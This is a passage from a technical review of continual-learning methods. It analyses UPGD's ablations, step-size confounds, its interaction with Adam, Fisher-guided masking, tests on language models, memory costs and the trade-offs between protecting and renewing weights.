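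Weight decay and noise each improved SGD on their own. Decay seemed to matter more than noise on input-permuted MNIST and label-permuted mini-ImageNet. With both, the network's accuracy stayed level. Adding the gate made accuracy improve steadily on all three label-permuted problems, but helped only slightly on input-permuted MNIST.

Removing parts of UPGD gave similar results. On the label-permuted problems, SGD with the gate alone kept improving, and adding weight decay and noise made no significant difference. On the permuted digits, the gate alone stopped SGD's decline, but accuracy and plasticity were better when the gate was combined with weight decay and noise.

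Elsayed and Mahmood concluded from an ablation in the 2023 version of the work that decay and noise are both important in continual learning, although UPGD learned quite well without decay. The later experiments narrow this conclusion to problems in which old features become useless. When features stay useful, UPGD mainly protects weights in practice, so it is less surprising that streaming EWC, which only protects them, can match it on those problems.

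### A missing control for step size

These ablations leave open another explanation for the gate's benefit. A typical gate is close to 0.5, so adding the gate cuts the typical step by about half, as well as slowing useful weights relative to the others.

Elsayed and Mahmood searched step sizes only in powers of ten, from 0.1 down to 0.0001. UPGD-W did best at 0.01 on all four image problems, which gives a typical effective step size of about 0.005. They did not test ordinary SGD at 0.005. SGD with weight decay did best at 0.001 on the permuted digits and 0.01 on the three label-permuted problems. Relative to the gradient, UPGD-W's typical steps were therefore five times as large as SGD's on the digits and half as large on the other problems.

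Some of UPGD's advantage may come from this intermediate step size, though Elsayed and Mahmood did not test this. An easy control would be to replace every gate with the constant 0.5, which turns UPGD-W into shrink and perturb with half the step size and twice the decay setting. For the permuted digits, this means a step size of 0.005, a decay of 0.02 and noise of 0.1. For EMNIST and mini-ImageNet, where UPGD-W's best settings had no decay and almost no noise, the control is essentially plain SGD with a step size of 0.005.

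This control matters more because the paper also found that UPGD beat SGD on ordinary MNIST, with no permutations. Protection could help there, since each new image can disturb what the network learned from earlier ones. But smaller steps also help, because noisy gradients keep moving a weight around after it has settled near its best value, and halving a small step size roughly halves the variance of that movement.

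Two results also suggest that step size doesn't explain everything. First, the search included step sizes above and below 0.005, and SGD with the better of them still did not show the steady improvement that the gate produced on shuffled labels. For step size to explain the difference, 0.005 would have to behave quite differently from both neighbours. Second, Ramesh and colleagues included 0.005 in their search on label-permuted EMNIST, and plain SGD still did poorly. They used leaky ReLU units, which pass a weak signal when their input is negative, and a stream five times as long, so their test is a close but inexact substitute for the missing control.

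On shuffled labels, the half-step explanation is therefore more likely to account for part of UPGD's lead than all of it. On permuted digits, adding the gate to noise and decay improved results only slightly, and a better-chosen step size might well produce a similar gain.

### Steady improvement without utility

Simpler methods can also keep a network improving when the labels change. In *Weight Clipping for Deep Continual and Reinforcement Learning*, Elsayed, Lan and colleagues (2024) limit every weight to a fixed multiple of its starting range. For example, if weights start between −0.1 and 0.1 and the multiple is 2, the method clips them to between −0.2 and 0.2 after each update. It doesn't use utility, so it applies the same rule however much a weight contributes to performance.

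Elsayed and colleagues tested clipping on three of the same streams, again with a million samples and 20 runs, but with leaky ReLU units. On input-permuted digits, almost every method except plain SGD and Adam held its accuracy. On label-permuted EMNIST and mini-ImageNet, only clipping kept improving, while shrink-and-perturb and L2 Init held steady. They suggest that clipping preserves useful features because, unlike those two methods, it does not constantly pull weights towards a particular point.

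Two members of that team, Elsayed and Mahmood, also developed UPGD, but the comparison did not include it. The result still matters for interpreting UPGD's forgetting score. Rising accuracy from task to task shows that a network is building on what it has learned, but not that it has identified and protected its useful weights, because keeping weights small enough to change may be enough to produce the same rise.

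Decay on the last layer alone may work even better. The table compares its average online accuracy with that of other methods in Ramesh and colleagues' EMNIST experiments. The last column is for an easier variant in which 24 of the 47 classes kept their labels throughout.

| Method | All labels change | 24 classes keep their labels |
|---|---|---|
| SGD | 25.8% | 73.5% |
| SGD, decay on all layers | 33.5% | 69.4% |
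| SGD with weight clipping | 61.2% | 71.9% |
| SGD, fixed decay on the last layer only | 80.1% | 83.0% |

When all the labels changed, decay on the last layer did far better than the same kind of decay on all layers. The UPGD experiments tested decay only on all layers together, and Ramesh and colleagues did not run UPGD, so these experiments don't show whether UPGD's weight-by-weight scoring would beat a fixed rule that clears old label assignments. The fixed rule depends heavily on its decay rate. With a rate a hundred times smaller, accuracy in the first column fell to 53.1%.

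The variant with stable classes would be a more demanding test of selective protection. Some output weights should change and others should stay, so a method that can tell them apart has more to gain than when every label changes. Uniform decay and clipping both did worse than plain SGD on this variant, probably because they weakened assignments that were still correct. Adapting the decay rate for each last-layer weight raised the best result to 84.6%.

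### Tests by other groups

Independent comparisons with UPGD are rare. *NeuMoSync* (2026), for instance, compares its method with ten others on image problems with random or shuffled labels. The ten include continual backpropagation, ReDo, L2 Init and EWC, but not UPGD.

*FOGO* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2026) did include it. The paper's optimizer, also called FOGO, stores a compressed record of past update directions and removes the parts of new updates that conflict with them. In one experiment, an 18-layer network learned CIFAR-10 in five tasks, each with new classes, and then had to choose among all ten classes. This directly tests whether the network can still recognize old classes, which UPGD's own image experiments did not do. All the optimizers used the same replay method with 200 stored examples. The table shows average final accuracy on the five tasks over five runs, with average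 forgetting in brackets.

| Optimizer | Two classes per task | Tasks of unequal size |
|---|---|---|
| Adam | 38.5% (52.2 points) | 41.2% (52.9 points) |
| Muon | 26.6% (65.9 points) | 28.5% (66.5 points) |
| UPGD | 16.4% (64.0 points) | 20.0% (72.3 points) |
| FOGO | 43.8% (50.3 points) | 44.5% (52.7 points) |

Muon is a recent optimizer that evens out the strength of different directions in each update. UPGD had the lowest accuracy in both sequences, at less than half of Adam's, and its results suggest that it retained almost nothing. The last task in the unequal sequence contained a single class, so a network that assigned every image to that class would get 100% on that task and zero on the other four, for an average of 20%. UPGD averaged 20.04%, with a standard deviation of 0.08 points.

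Nguyen and colleagues explain that UPGD estimates utility from the current task, so it gives too little protection to weights needed for earlier classes. This fits how the trace works, since it fades during a long stretch without the old classes. Replayed examples should slow the fading, but 200 stored images may be too few to keep the utilities of old weights high. Even a perfect trace would have limited effect, because the gate lets through at least 27% of each update.

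The comparison is nevertheless a poor guide to UPGD's best performance. The setup lists one learning rate, 0.002, and no separate search for UPGD. That rate is high for Adam, which rescales each gradient, but low for UPGD, which doesn't. In Elsayed and Mahmood's experiments, the best step size for UPGD-W was 10 to 100 times that of Adam with weight decay. If UPGD used the shared rate, it probably learned too slowly. The 16.4% average in the first column offers some support. A network that knew only the last pair of classes would need about 82% accuracy on that pair to reach this average, which is modest for two classes after 20 passes through the data.

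Unlike streaming learning, the experiment also used batches of 128 images, repeated passes and stored examples. UPGD made about 1,600 updates per task and fewer than 8,000 in total, compared with a million in the original tests. Its failure is evidence against using it as a drop-in replacement for Adam in this kind of training, but it provides little evidence about how a tuned UPGD would perform on a long stream.

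Continual backpropagation did better in another of Nguyen and colleagues' experiments, but it did not reduce forgetting. A pretrained network learned to recognize seven kinds of object in photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, one style after another. Without replay, average accuracy was 82.8% with continual backpropagation and 83.3% with Adam, and forgetting was 15.9 and 15.5 points. These differences are well within the variation between runs. The network probably lost little plasticity over four tasks, so resets had little to restore.

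## Running these rules with Adam and with pretrained models

UPGD's image experiments used plain gradient steps, but most developers train large networks with Adam or its variant AdamW. Adam rescales every weight's step, so a gate must be applied after the rescaling to work properly.

For each weight, Adam keeps a running average $m$ of the gradient and a running average $v$ of the squared gradient, usually with decay rates of 0.9 and 0.999. It corrects both for their start at zero and then applies

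$$w \leftarrow w - \alpha\,\frac{\hat m}{\sqrt{\hat v} + \epsilon},$$

where the tiny constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. Suppose a gate multiplies all of a weight's gradients by 0.27, the smallest value that UPGD's scaling normally allows. The average gradient falls to 27% of its former size. The average squared gradient falls to about 7%, and its square root to 27%. The two reductions cancel. The table follows a weight with a steady gradient of 0.5 and a step size of 0.001.

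| Quantity | No gate | Gate before Adam | Gate after Adam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient entering the averages | 0.5 | 0.135 | 0.5 |
| $\hat m$ | 0.5 | 0.135 | 0.5 |
| $\sqrt{\hat v}$ | 0.5 | 0.135 | 0.5 |
| Ratio | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Step | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.00027 |

A misplaced gate still has a temporary effect when its value changes, because $v$ adapts about a hundred times more slowly than $m$. If the gate on this weight falls from 0.5 to 0.27, the step drops to 55% of its full size after 50 updates, then recovers to 73% after 1,000 and 95% after 3,000. A rising gate is riskier, because if the weight becomes harmful and its gate opens from 0.27 to 0.95, its steps are briefly almost three times the normal size.

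The noise also has to be added after Adam rescales the gradient. If a weight has no gradient and the noise enters Adam's averages, Adam divides the noise by its own typical size. The weight then moves by about $0.23\alpha$ per step whether $\sigma$ is 0.001 or 0.1, so $\sigma$ no longer controls how far the weight moves.

Consolidation penalties are less affected by this problem. They leave the task gradient unchanged and add a second gradient that pulls each weight towards an anchor value. Dividing both gradients by the same number doesn't change the point where they balance.

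### When Adam undoes the protection

Hu, Yu and colleagues (2026) call this cancellation the *attenuate-then-adapt conflict* in *Hidden Failure Modes of Gradient Modification under Adam in Continual Learning*. They studied it mainly in methods like that of Garg and colleagues, set here to remove a share $p$ of each new gradient along directions that mattered for earlier tasks. If the reduced gradient enters both averages, Adam's multiplier for it should grow by a factor of $1/(1-p)$. For $p = 0.5$ the predicted factor is 2, and Hu and colleagues measured 2.14 in a 256-million-parameter language model. Across eight values of $p$, prediction and measurement differed by less than 8%. The calculation is exact only when the protected direction is a single weight, as it is for UPGD's gate.

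Their repair puts the reduced gradient into $m$ and the original gradient into $v$. For a constant gate, this gives the same step as gating Adam's finished update. They trained the model on eight kinds of text in sequence, such as news, books and medical abstracts, and scored forgetting by how far its performance on each kind fell from its best. The score was 12.6 without protection, 11.0 with the reduced gradient in both $m$ and $v$, and 9.1 with the repair. Keeping the reduced gradient in both but rescaling $v$ to correct the step size along the protected directions lowered the score from 11.0 to 9.4, so most of the repair's improvement came from correcting the step size.

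They also tested a rule that closely resembles UPGD's gate. It multiplies each weight's gradient by $1 - \lambda \times \text{importance}$, where the importance comes from Fisher information. The table gives the forgetting scores on a two-task sequence.

| $\lambda$ | Growth in Adam's scaling factor | Forgetting, reduced gradient in both averages | Forgetting, repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.06 | 10.4 | 10.1 |
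| 0.5 | 1.58 | 11.1 | 9.7 |
| 0.8 | 2.08 | 12.0 | 9.4 |

Without the repair, a setting meant to increase protection increased forgetting instead. Someone tuning $\lambda$ under these conditions could easily conclude that the importance scores were useless.

The repair can also backfire. In a harder sequence, successive texts produced gradients along many of the same directions. Forgetting was 13.2 without protection and 12.8 with Garg and colleagues' method, so Adam had undone nearly all of that method's benefit. The repair with a fixed $p$ did worse than no protection, at 14.1. A fixed strength probably blocks changes that the old and new texts both need. Hu and colleagues therefore reduce $p$ as more of the new gradient falls along protected directions:

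$$p = 0.5\,(1 - s).$$

Here $s$ is a running average of the share of the squared gradient that lies along those directions. If $s$ is 0.6, $p$ falls to 0.2. With this rule, forgetting was 9.4. By contrast, UPGD's gate protects a useful weight by the same amount no matter how much of the new gradient falls on useful weights.

Some results don't fit the explanation well. Gradient descent with momentum has no $v$, so the repair should make no difference there, yet it lowered forgetting from 11.8 to 10.9, almost half the improvement seen with Adam. Hu and colleagues also report two different scores, 12.1 and 13.4, for what appears to be the same control, in which only $v$ receives the reduced gradient. The cancellation follows from Adam's formula, but these discrepancies make it harder to say how much forgetting it causes.

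The effect extends to larger models. Hu and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on TRACE, a sequence of eight language tasks. They used *LoRA*, which freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices. The repair raised average accuracy from 51.9% to 55.4% for the direction-based method and from 52.6% to 54.1% for importance-based gates. Their complete method requires information about roughly when a task ends, which UPGD does not.

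### AdaUPGD and policy collapse

Elsayed and Mahmood had already put the gate in the right place in *AdaUPGD*, their adaptive version of UPGD. For every weight, it computes the utility trace from the original gradient, updates Adam's two averages with that same gradient, and then applies

$$w \leftarrow w - \alpha\left(\frac{\hat m}{\sqrt{\hat v} + \epsilon} + \xi\right)(1 - \bar U).$$

The update applies momentum, normalization, noise and the gate, in that order. Because the gate comes last, it also shrinks steps caused by momentum that built up before the weight became useful.

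They tested AdaUPGD on *policy collapse*, a gradual fall in an agent's reward during long training, which Dohare and colleagues had seen with a simulated ant. They trained agents to control robots in the MuJoCo physics simulator, using PPO at its default settings with either Adam or AdaUPGD. Average performance across 40 runs rose at first and then dropped with Adam, but kept improving with AdaUPGD.

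AdaUPGD used Adam's values for $\beta_1$, $\beta_2$ and $\epsilon$, and noise with $\sigma = 0.001$. Elsayed and Mahmood describe its step size as robust across environments without tuning. But they changed the utility decay rate from 0.999 to 0.9 for two humanoid tasks, walking and standing up, which shortens the trace's memory from about a thousand updates to about ten. The useful weights may change faster in these tasks because a humanoid has many joints to coordinate, but the experiment doesn't test that explanation.

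The noise was almost certainly too small to renew weights directly. A weight with no gradient and no utility receives noise of $0.001 \times 0.5 \times \alpha$ per update. Over a million updates, this typically moves the weight by $0.5\alpha$, or half of one full Adam step. AdaUPGD also has no weight decay, so the gate probably accounts for most of its advantage.

A typical gate near 0.5 also roughly halves the step, as it does in plain UPGD, and the experiment has no run of Adam at half its step size. That control would be useful because large policy changes seem to accompany the collapse. Elsayed and colleagues, in their work on weight clipping, measured how far PPO's current policy differed from the one before the update. In the MuJoCo tasks where performance collapsed under Adam, this difference grew, but with clipping it stayed small and the agents kept improving. Clipping uses no utility,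 so preventing this collapse does not necessarily require a method that identifies useful weights.

### Masks for fine-tuning language models

Developers who fine-tune a pretrained language model usually worry more about forgetting than about lost plasticity. *Learning Dynamics of Continual Learning* (2026) reports that models fine-tuned with AdamW on successive tasks found later tasks mildly harder to fit, but their loss of plasticity was limited. However, the sequence was short, and the researchers restarted Adam's averages at every task. The result is consistent with Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues' much longer training runs, in which larger models kept their plasticity for longer. A method that protects weights without renewing them may therefore be enough for a few rounds of fine-tuning.

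Tan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *FGGM*, protect weights with a binary *mask*, a gate that is either fully open or fully closed. Their method, Fisher-guided gradient masking, prepares a new mask for each task:

1. It computes every weight's empirical Fisher information (its average squared gradient) on the new task's data.
2. In each layer, it adds up the scores of all the weights coming into a unit, so that it trains or freezes those weights together.
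3. It sets a threshold at a chosen quantile of the scores. The threshold adapts to their scale, so the same share of weights passes even if every score is a thousand times smaller.
4. It gives weights above the threshold a mask of 1 and the rest a mask of 0.
5. During training, it multiplies every gradient by the mask.

A mask of zero still works when applied to the gradient before Adam's normalization. If all of a weight's gradients are zero, their running average $m$ is zero too, and so is the step. However, AdamW applies weight decay separately from the gradient, so it can still shrink a masked weight.

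Tan and colleagues measure importance on the *new* task, train the most important weights and freeze the rest. UPGD and elastic weight consolidation instead limit how much the highest-scoring weights can change. Tan and colleagues' mask is not based on which weights the old tasks need, so a weight that matters to both old and new tasks stays fully trainable. Their method protects old tasks by changing fewer weights overall. It does not perturb or reset the frozen weights.

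The main experiment used a Qwen2 model with 1.5 billion parameters and the eight TRACE tasks. "General ability" in the table is the average score on six standard benchmarks in areas such as general knowledge and school mathematics. MIGU is an earlier masking method that trains only the weights that produce large layer outputs. Replay also trains on stored examples from earlier tasks.

| Method | General ability | TRACE tasks |
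|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 52.45 | 31.19 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 50.89 | 49.22 |
| LoRA | 49.48 | 43.02 |
| Replay | 53.66 | 51.64 |
| MIGU | 55.21 | 44.08 |
| Fisher-guided masking | 55.75 | 46.00 |

Fisher-guided masking beat MIGU on both measures, but it learned the TRACE tasks less well than ordinary fine-tuning. With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2 model, it led MIGU by about two points on each measure. Tan and colleagues don't report how much results varied between runs, so the half-point lead in general ability at 1.5 billion parameters may be due to chance.

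These results use a masking rate of 0.7. According to the paper's text, this trains the top 30% of weights, but the published formula would train the top 70%. The results fit the text, since higher rates improved general ability and reduced performance on TRACE. At 0.9, the scores were 57.65 for general ability and 40.12 on TRACE. At 0.5, where the text and formula agree, they were 53.81 and 49.56, both better than ordinary fine-tuning. Tan and colleagues chose 0.7 to match MIGU, but 0.5 looks like the better setting for learning the new tasks.

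The method needs the new task's data in advance to build the mask, so it suits planned fine-tuning better than learning from a stream. It also keeps each mask fixed for a whole task, whereas UPGD can change a weight's gate at every step.

### UPGD on mathematics problems

Published tests of UPGD on language models are rare. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) included UPGD as a baseline in *Towards Eliminating Catastrophic Forgetting in the Curriculum Learning of Math Reasoning Tasks*. They trained three models on mathematics problems in order of difficulty, using four or five levels from each of three datasets. The datasets were GSM8K (simple word problems), MATH (harder problems) and cn_k12 (school questions in varied formats).

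They set UPGD's noise to zero to match the other methods, so they tested its gate but not its renewal of low-utility weights. The table compares ordinary training with UPGD. Each figure is the relative fall in accuracy from just after the model learned a level to the end of training, averaged over levels and four runs. A negative figure means later training improved performance on earlier levels.

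| Model | GSM8K | MATH | cn_k12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 1.06% → −0.08% | 2.38% → −0.37% | 1.46% → 0.60% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 0.62% → 0.54% | 1.14% → 1.08% | 1.57% → 0.06% |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 0.47% → 0.30% | 1.83% → 1.11% | 1.47% → 1.93% |

UPGD reduced forgetting in eight of the nine comparisons and raised overall accuracy in six. The change in accuracy ranged from a gain of 1.75 percentage points to a loss of 1.24. Yang and colleagues' own method, a version of elastic weight consolidation that computes importance from selected training examples, had less forgetting than UPGD in all nine comparisons and higher accuracy in eight.

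There was little forgetting to prevent, and small differences may be noise. Replaying old examples normally reduces forgetting, but here it increased forgetting in seven of the nine comparisons.

Among billions of weights, a few utilities are also likely to be far above the rest, and such outliers push almost all of UPGD's gates towards 0.5. Yang and colleagues do not say where they applied the gate. If they applied it before Adam's normalization, its effect would mostly have cancelled out. If they applied it after any normalization, UPGD would have amounted to ordinary training with about half the learning rate. They had already lowered the learning rates because higher ones sharply reduced accuracy at every level, so a further halving could plausibly reduce forgetting by itself.

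No published experiment appears to have run UPGD with its noise on a language model.

### Memory and time

UPGD's utility traces take as much memory as the weights. For a model with a billion weights, the traces add 4 gigabytes when both are stored as 32-bit numbers.

| Stored numbers | Adam | AdaUPGD |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 4 GB | 4 GB |
| Gradients | 4 GB | 4 GB |
| Adam's two averages | 8 GB | 8 GB |
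| Utility traces | – | 4 GB |
| Total | 16 GB | 20 GB |

The trace adds 25% to this total. The total doesn't include the unit outputs, which training also has to store. A streaming consolidation penalty would add 8 gigabytes for its anchors and importances. Using the second-order utility also requires storing each weight's curvature, but only until the learner has updated the trace.

Storing the traces as 16-bit numbers would halve the memory they use, but slow traces could stop updating. In the common bfloat16 format, neighbouring values differ by 0.4% to 0.8%. A trace with $\beta_u = 0.999$ moves a thousandth of the way towards each new utility. Ordinary rounding erases this change unless the new utility differs from the trace by at least two to four times the trace's size.

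The unit-wise version of UPGD saves more memory by keeping only one trace per hidden unit. LoRA also saves memory, because only the added matrices change and so only they need traces. The traces for ten million trainable weights would take 40 megabytes.

Elsayed and Mahmood timed each method's updates on a network with hidden layers of 1,024 and 512 units, averaging over 10,000 updates on batches of 100 images of digits. They published the times as a bar chart without numerical values. With the first-order utility, the extra work per weight is a few multiplications, a sigmoid and a random number. The learner does this work once per update regardless of batch size, while the computation needed for the gradient grows with the batch.

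The relative overhead therefore shrinks as batches grow. Computing gradients takes roughly six operations per weight for each token of text. If UPGD's extra work takes the equivalent of 20 operations per weight, it adds about 0.003% to the computation for an update on 100,000 tokens. For a streaming learner that updates on every sample, the extra work could take more computation than the gradient itself, so timings on batches of 100 understate the relative overhead in the streaming setting Elsayed and Mahmood designed UPGD for.

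Developers usually split large models across many processors, but UPGD's scaling requires the largest utility in the whole network before any weight can change. Each processor shares only one number, but all of them must wait for the result at every update. The local version of UPGD mostly avoids this wait because it compares only the weights coming into the same unit.

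## When protection and renewal conflict: choosing settings and spotting failure

A utility score reflects the learner's current data. If an earlier task needs a weight but the current task doesn't use it, the weight gets the same score as one that has never been useful. UPGD adds noise to both, and a reset method may replace both. If the earlier task returns, the network no longer has the learned value that task needs.

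Suppose a stream switches from task A to task B for 2,500 steps and then back to A. A weight that only A uses has zero utility during B, so its utility trace shrinks by the factor $\beta_u$ at every step. When A returns, about 78% of the trace remains if $\beta_u = 0.9999$ (since $0.9999^{2500} \approx 0.78$), about 8% if $\beta_u = 0.999$, and almost none if $\beta_u = 0.9$.

These figures assume the weight had been useful long enough for its trace to settle. A slow trace also rises slowly, so if the weight became useful only when A began, 2,500 steps before B, a trace with a decay rate of 0.9999 reaches just 22% of the weight's utility by the end of A and falls to 17% by the end of B.

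| Decay rate | Trace left after B, long-useful weight | Trace left after B, weight useful only since A began | Share of update at the end of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| 0.999 | 8% | 8% | 48% |
| 0.9997 | 47% | 25% | 38% |
| 0.9999 | 78% | 17% | 31% |

The last column is for a weight that had long been useful and had the highest utility in the network, assuming another weight keeps the scale $\eta$ unchanged.

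When a learner trains on a task for $L$ steps and then doesn't see it for $R$ steps, the decay rate that preserves the most utility satisfies $\beta_u^L = R/(R+L)$. If the two periods are equal, this rate preserves a quarter of the utility. If task A is absent for 10,000 steps after 2,500 steps of practice, even the best rate preserves only 8%. A single utility trace therefore can't preserve much about a task that the learner practises briefly and rarely.

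UPGD's gate also limits how much a long trace can protect a weight. Averaged over B, the long-useful weight receives 29% of its update with a decay rate of 0.9999, 41% with 0.999 and 50% with 0.9. A steady gradient would therefore move it 58% as far with the longest trace as with the shortest.

### What happens to an idle weight

An idle weight receives no gradient if it leaves a unit that is silent throughout B, so only noise and weight decay can change it. With the settings that Elsayed and Mahmood found best on input-permuted digits, decay removes 22% of such a weight in 2,500 steps, and the noise accumulates to about 0.02. With their best settings on label-permuted EMNIST, there is no decay and the noise accumulates to only about 0.00025, so the weight barely changes during B, whatever its trace.

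Resets are harsher. With 100 mature units in a layer and a replacement rate of 0.0001, continual backpropagation makes 25 resets during B. Its utility average fades within a few hundred steps, so if 15 units serve only A, it could reset all of them before A returns. Selective weight reinitialization keeps no running average of utility, and at the reset interval that worked best on permuted digits, it would reset weights at least once during B.

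A long trace causes the opposite error when A never returns. With a decay factor of 0.9999, a weight that only A used still has 37% of its old trace after 10,000 steps, or four tasks of 2,500 steps. Throughout those steps, the gate makes the weight slower to take on a new use.

When new data contradict an established weight, it isn't immediately clear whether the weight is outdated or just temporarily out of use. Two update rules treat this case in opposite ways. With a short trace, first-order UPGD opens the gate when the gradient pulls a weight towards zero, so the weight changes quickly. *Active Continual Learning with Metaplastic Binary Bayesian Neural Networks* (Cottart, Ballet and colleagues, 2026) slows such changes. Each weight is either +1 or −1, and a trainable number sets the probability of each value. Suppose a weight is almost certainly +1, the gradient has size 1, and the maximum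 step size is set to 1. The step size is then 1 if the gradient supports the current sign, but only 0.2 if it opposes it. The sign therefore changes only if the contrary evidence persists.

That rule suits streams in which old knowledge usually becomes relevant again, while UPGD's suits streams in which contradicted knowledge is usually obsolete.

### Reading the tuned settings

Elsayed and Mahmood's best decay rates show which kind of usefulness mattered in their experiments. The table gives the rates for UPGD (with weight decay on the image problems) and for the non-protecting version, which gates only the noise. The last column shows how much of UPGD's trace remains after one task.

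| Problem | Steps per task | UPGD | Non-protecting UPGD | UPGD's trace after one task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input-permuted MNIST | 5,000 | 0.9999 | 0.9999 | 61% |
| Label-permuted CIFAR-10 | 2,500 | 0.999 | 0.999 | 8% |
| Label-permuted EMNIST | 2,500 | 0.9 | 0.9999 | 0% |
| Label-permuted mini-ImageNet | 2,500 | 0.9 | 0.999 | 0% |
| Regression with a flipping sign | 200 | 0.9 | 0.999 | 0% |

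A rate of 0.9 gives a memory of about ten samples, so on EMNIST and mini-ImageNet, UPGD protected weights that were useful at that moment. The tasks kept using the same features, so those features never became idle. Old tasks also did not return, since it is practically impossible for a random permutation of 47 or 100 labels to repeat exactly. A search based on online accuracy therefore gave no advantage to settings that retain idle knowledge.

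The rate of 0.9999 on input-permuted digits is surprising because the old pixel features become useless at every switch. The explanation is probably that the labels stay the same, so the output layer can remain useful from task to task while the first layer relearns. The output layer also tends to have the highest utilities, so a long trace protects weights that are still valid. On label-permuted problems, the output layer has to change at every switch, and a long trace would hinder that change.

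The rates in the other column support this reading. On EMNIST and mini-ImageNet, non-protecting UPGD did best with much longer traces. Without protection, a long trace does less harm because the gradient can still correct outdated weights at full strength.

The regression problem comes closest to the sequence A, B, A, since its original sign returns after 200 steps. The search included a rate of 0.999, which would have preserved 82% of the trace over that time, but 0.9 did best. The features are useful under both signs, while a long trace would protect output weights that have the wrong sign. So even this problem doesn't test whether UPGD can preserve a weight that one task needs and the next doesn't use.

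On three of the four image problems, the best rates were at the edge of the range searched, 0.9 to 0.9999, so an even shorter or longer memory might have done better. A rate of 0.9999 is not essential on permuted digits, since UPGD kept its plasticity in the 15-million-step run with a rate of 0.999.

The same tables show that a good memory length for one importance score may not suit another. On EMNIST, streaming elastic weight consolidation did best when it averaged squared gradients with a decay rate of 0.9999. A squared gradient measures sensitivity and can't turn negative when the labels change, so its long average probably goes out of date more slowly than that of first-order utility.

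### What the trade-off costs

Extra forgetting can cancel out gains in plasticity. *On the Implicit Adversariality of Catastrophic Forgetting in Deep Continual Learning* (Peng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) examines *gradient projection*, which removes the part of each update that would interfere with old tasks. Peng and colleagues used ConvNeXt, a modern image network, in place of the older networks in earlier studies. They also added *spectral regularization*, a penalty that keeps the rows of each weight matrix nearly perpendicular and close to length one. Plasticity rose by at least 10%, but average forgetting was then around 10%.

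The table shows results for one projection method on CIFAR-100 split into 20 tasks. The figures for the older network come from the method's original paper.

| Training | Accuracy just after learning each task | Later fall on earlier tasks (points) | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older network | 79.4% | 3.7 | 76.0% |
| ConvNeXt | 89.3% | 14.0 | 76.0% |
| ConvNeXt, spectral regularization | 93.1% | 10.7 | 82.9% |
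| The same, with backward projection | 91.2% | 0.9 | 90.3% |

The new network gained about ten points of plasticity and lost the same amount to forgetting, so its final accuracy did not improve. Spectral regularization improved both measures here and reduced forgetting in most of the other comparisons, so a method that increases plasticity doesn't always increase forgetting. The extra forgetting therefore seems to have come from the change of network.

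The last row adds Peng and colleagues' own method. Ordinary gradient projection limits updates based on the inputs each layer received on old tasks. Their method also limits updates based on the gradients at each layer's outputs. Adding it reduced plasticity by about two points and forgetting by almost ten.

They also found that gradient updates from a new task caused roughly a thousand times as much forgetting as random changes of the same size, which caused almost none. This was because nearly 10% of an update lay along the 0.06% of directions in which the old loss curved most sharply.

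For UPGD, this suggests that forgetting usually comes from the gradient and that cutting the noise will often do little to reduce it. But the noise can be large, with a squared length of about 2,800 at $\sigma = 0.1$ in the digit network. If the same thousandfold factor applied there, the noise would do as much harm in one step as a gradient with a squared length of 2.8. At $\sigma = 0.001$, the harm would be negligible.

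Weighting protection by importance doesn't remove the trade-off either. *Sequential Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting in Differentiable Resistor Networks* (2026) tested this in simulated electrical circuits trained by gradient descent. Pulling the important components more strongly towards their old values reduced forgetting further than pulling all of them equally, but the circuit learned the second task less well. Forgetting depended mainly on whether the second task required the two outputs to be in the opposite order from the first. Tasks that required the same order could share the circuit. Protection and renewal are therefore likely to conflict only mildly when consecutive tasks agree.

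Minimizing forgetting is not always best. *Forgetting is Everywhere* (2025) finds that training efficiency does not always rise as forgetting falls, even when the data never change, and argues that a learner with limited capacity has to discard some knowledge to absorb more.

The rigidity that Bonnet and colleagues saw over 200 pixel permutations also appears in longer streams. Cottart and colleagues trained small networks on 1,000 permutations, one sample at a time, and measured average accuracy on the last five. MESU reached 91.7% and plain SGD 66.6%. Online elastic weight consolidation reached 81.8% and synaptic intelligence 74.4%, although both were given the task boundaries. All four scored about 96% on a single task, so the differences came from the long sequence. However, this average doesn't measure how well the networks remembered earlier tasks.

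### Scoring weights on old data

Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues expect resets to make forgetting worse, and suggest computing utility on data from both earlier and current tasks. They would combine this with *rehearsal*, in which the network also trains on stored examples, and name iCaRL, which stores a small set of examples from each class. They did not test the combination.

Including even a few old examples when scoring weights could make a large difference for selective weight reinitialization, because its best threshold on permuted digits was only a hundred-thousandth of the layer's mean utility. Suppose 1% of the scoring examples come from task A, and a weight is about as useful for A as the average weight is for B. Its score is then about a hundredth of the mean, a thousand times the threshold, so the method doesn't reset it.

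This protection weakens as the network fits the stored examples, because their gradients shrink towards zero and $|gw|$ shrinks with them. The output sensitivity that memory-aware synapses use would avoid this problem because it doesn't depend on the loss. A streaming learner can't use either version, since it stores no examples.

### Renewing whole weight matrices

Han and colleagues describe a related dilemma for resets in general: cautious resets restore little plasticity, and aggressive ones erase useful knowledge. Their method, FIRE, does not rank weights. It replaces a weight matrix with the nearest matrix whose columns are perpendicular and have length one. A small distance between the two matrices serves as a proxy for stability, and the constraint on the columns serves as a proxy for plasticity. They prove that the closer a matrix is to meeting the constraint, the tighter the limits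 on the sharpness of the loss and on differences in activity between units. Dormant units are then less likely. Spectral regularization uses a penalty throughout training to push weights toward almost the same condition, whereas FIRE imposes it in a single step between periods of training.

FIRE approximates the solution by dividing the matrix by its overall size and then repeating $X \leftarrow 1.5X - 0.5XX^\top X$. Five repetitions worked well in the paper's experiments and added less than 1% to training time, but they don't fully equalize a very uneven matrix. In the earlier example of a layer with factors of 3 and 0.1, they raise the weaker factor only to about 0.25, so the ratio between the two falls from 30 to 4. So in practice, FIRE is a partial reset that changes very uneven layers the most.

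An advantage of FIRE for the sequence A, B, A is that a weight left idle during B doesn't drop to the bottom of a ranking. FIRE also needs no trace. However, its distance treats a change of 0.1 the same in an important weight as in a useless one, so it doesn't specifically protect A. Han and colleagues list its reliance on old data as their main limitation. Their experiments applied FIRE at chosen moments, either when new data arrived or halfway through training, so a streaming learner would need a fixed schedule or a way to detect changes.

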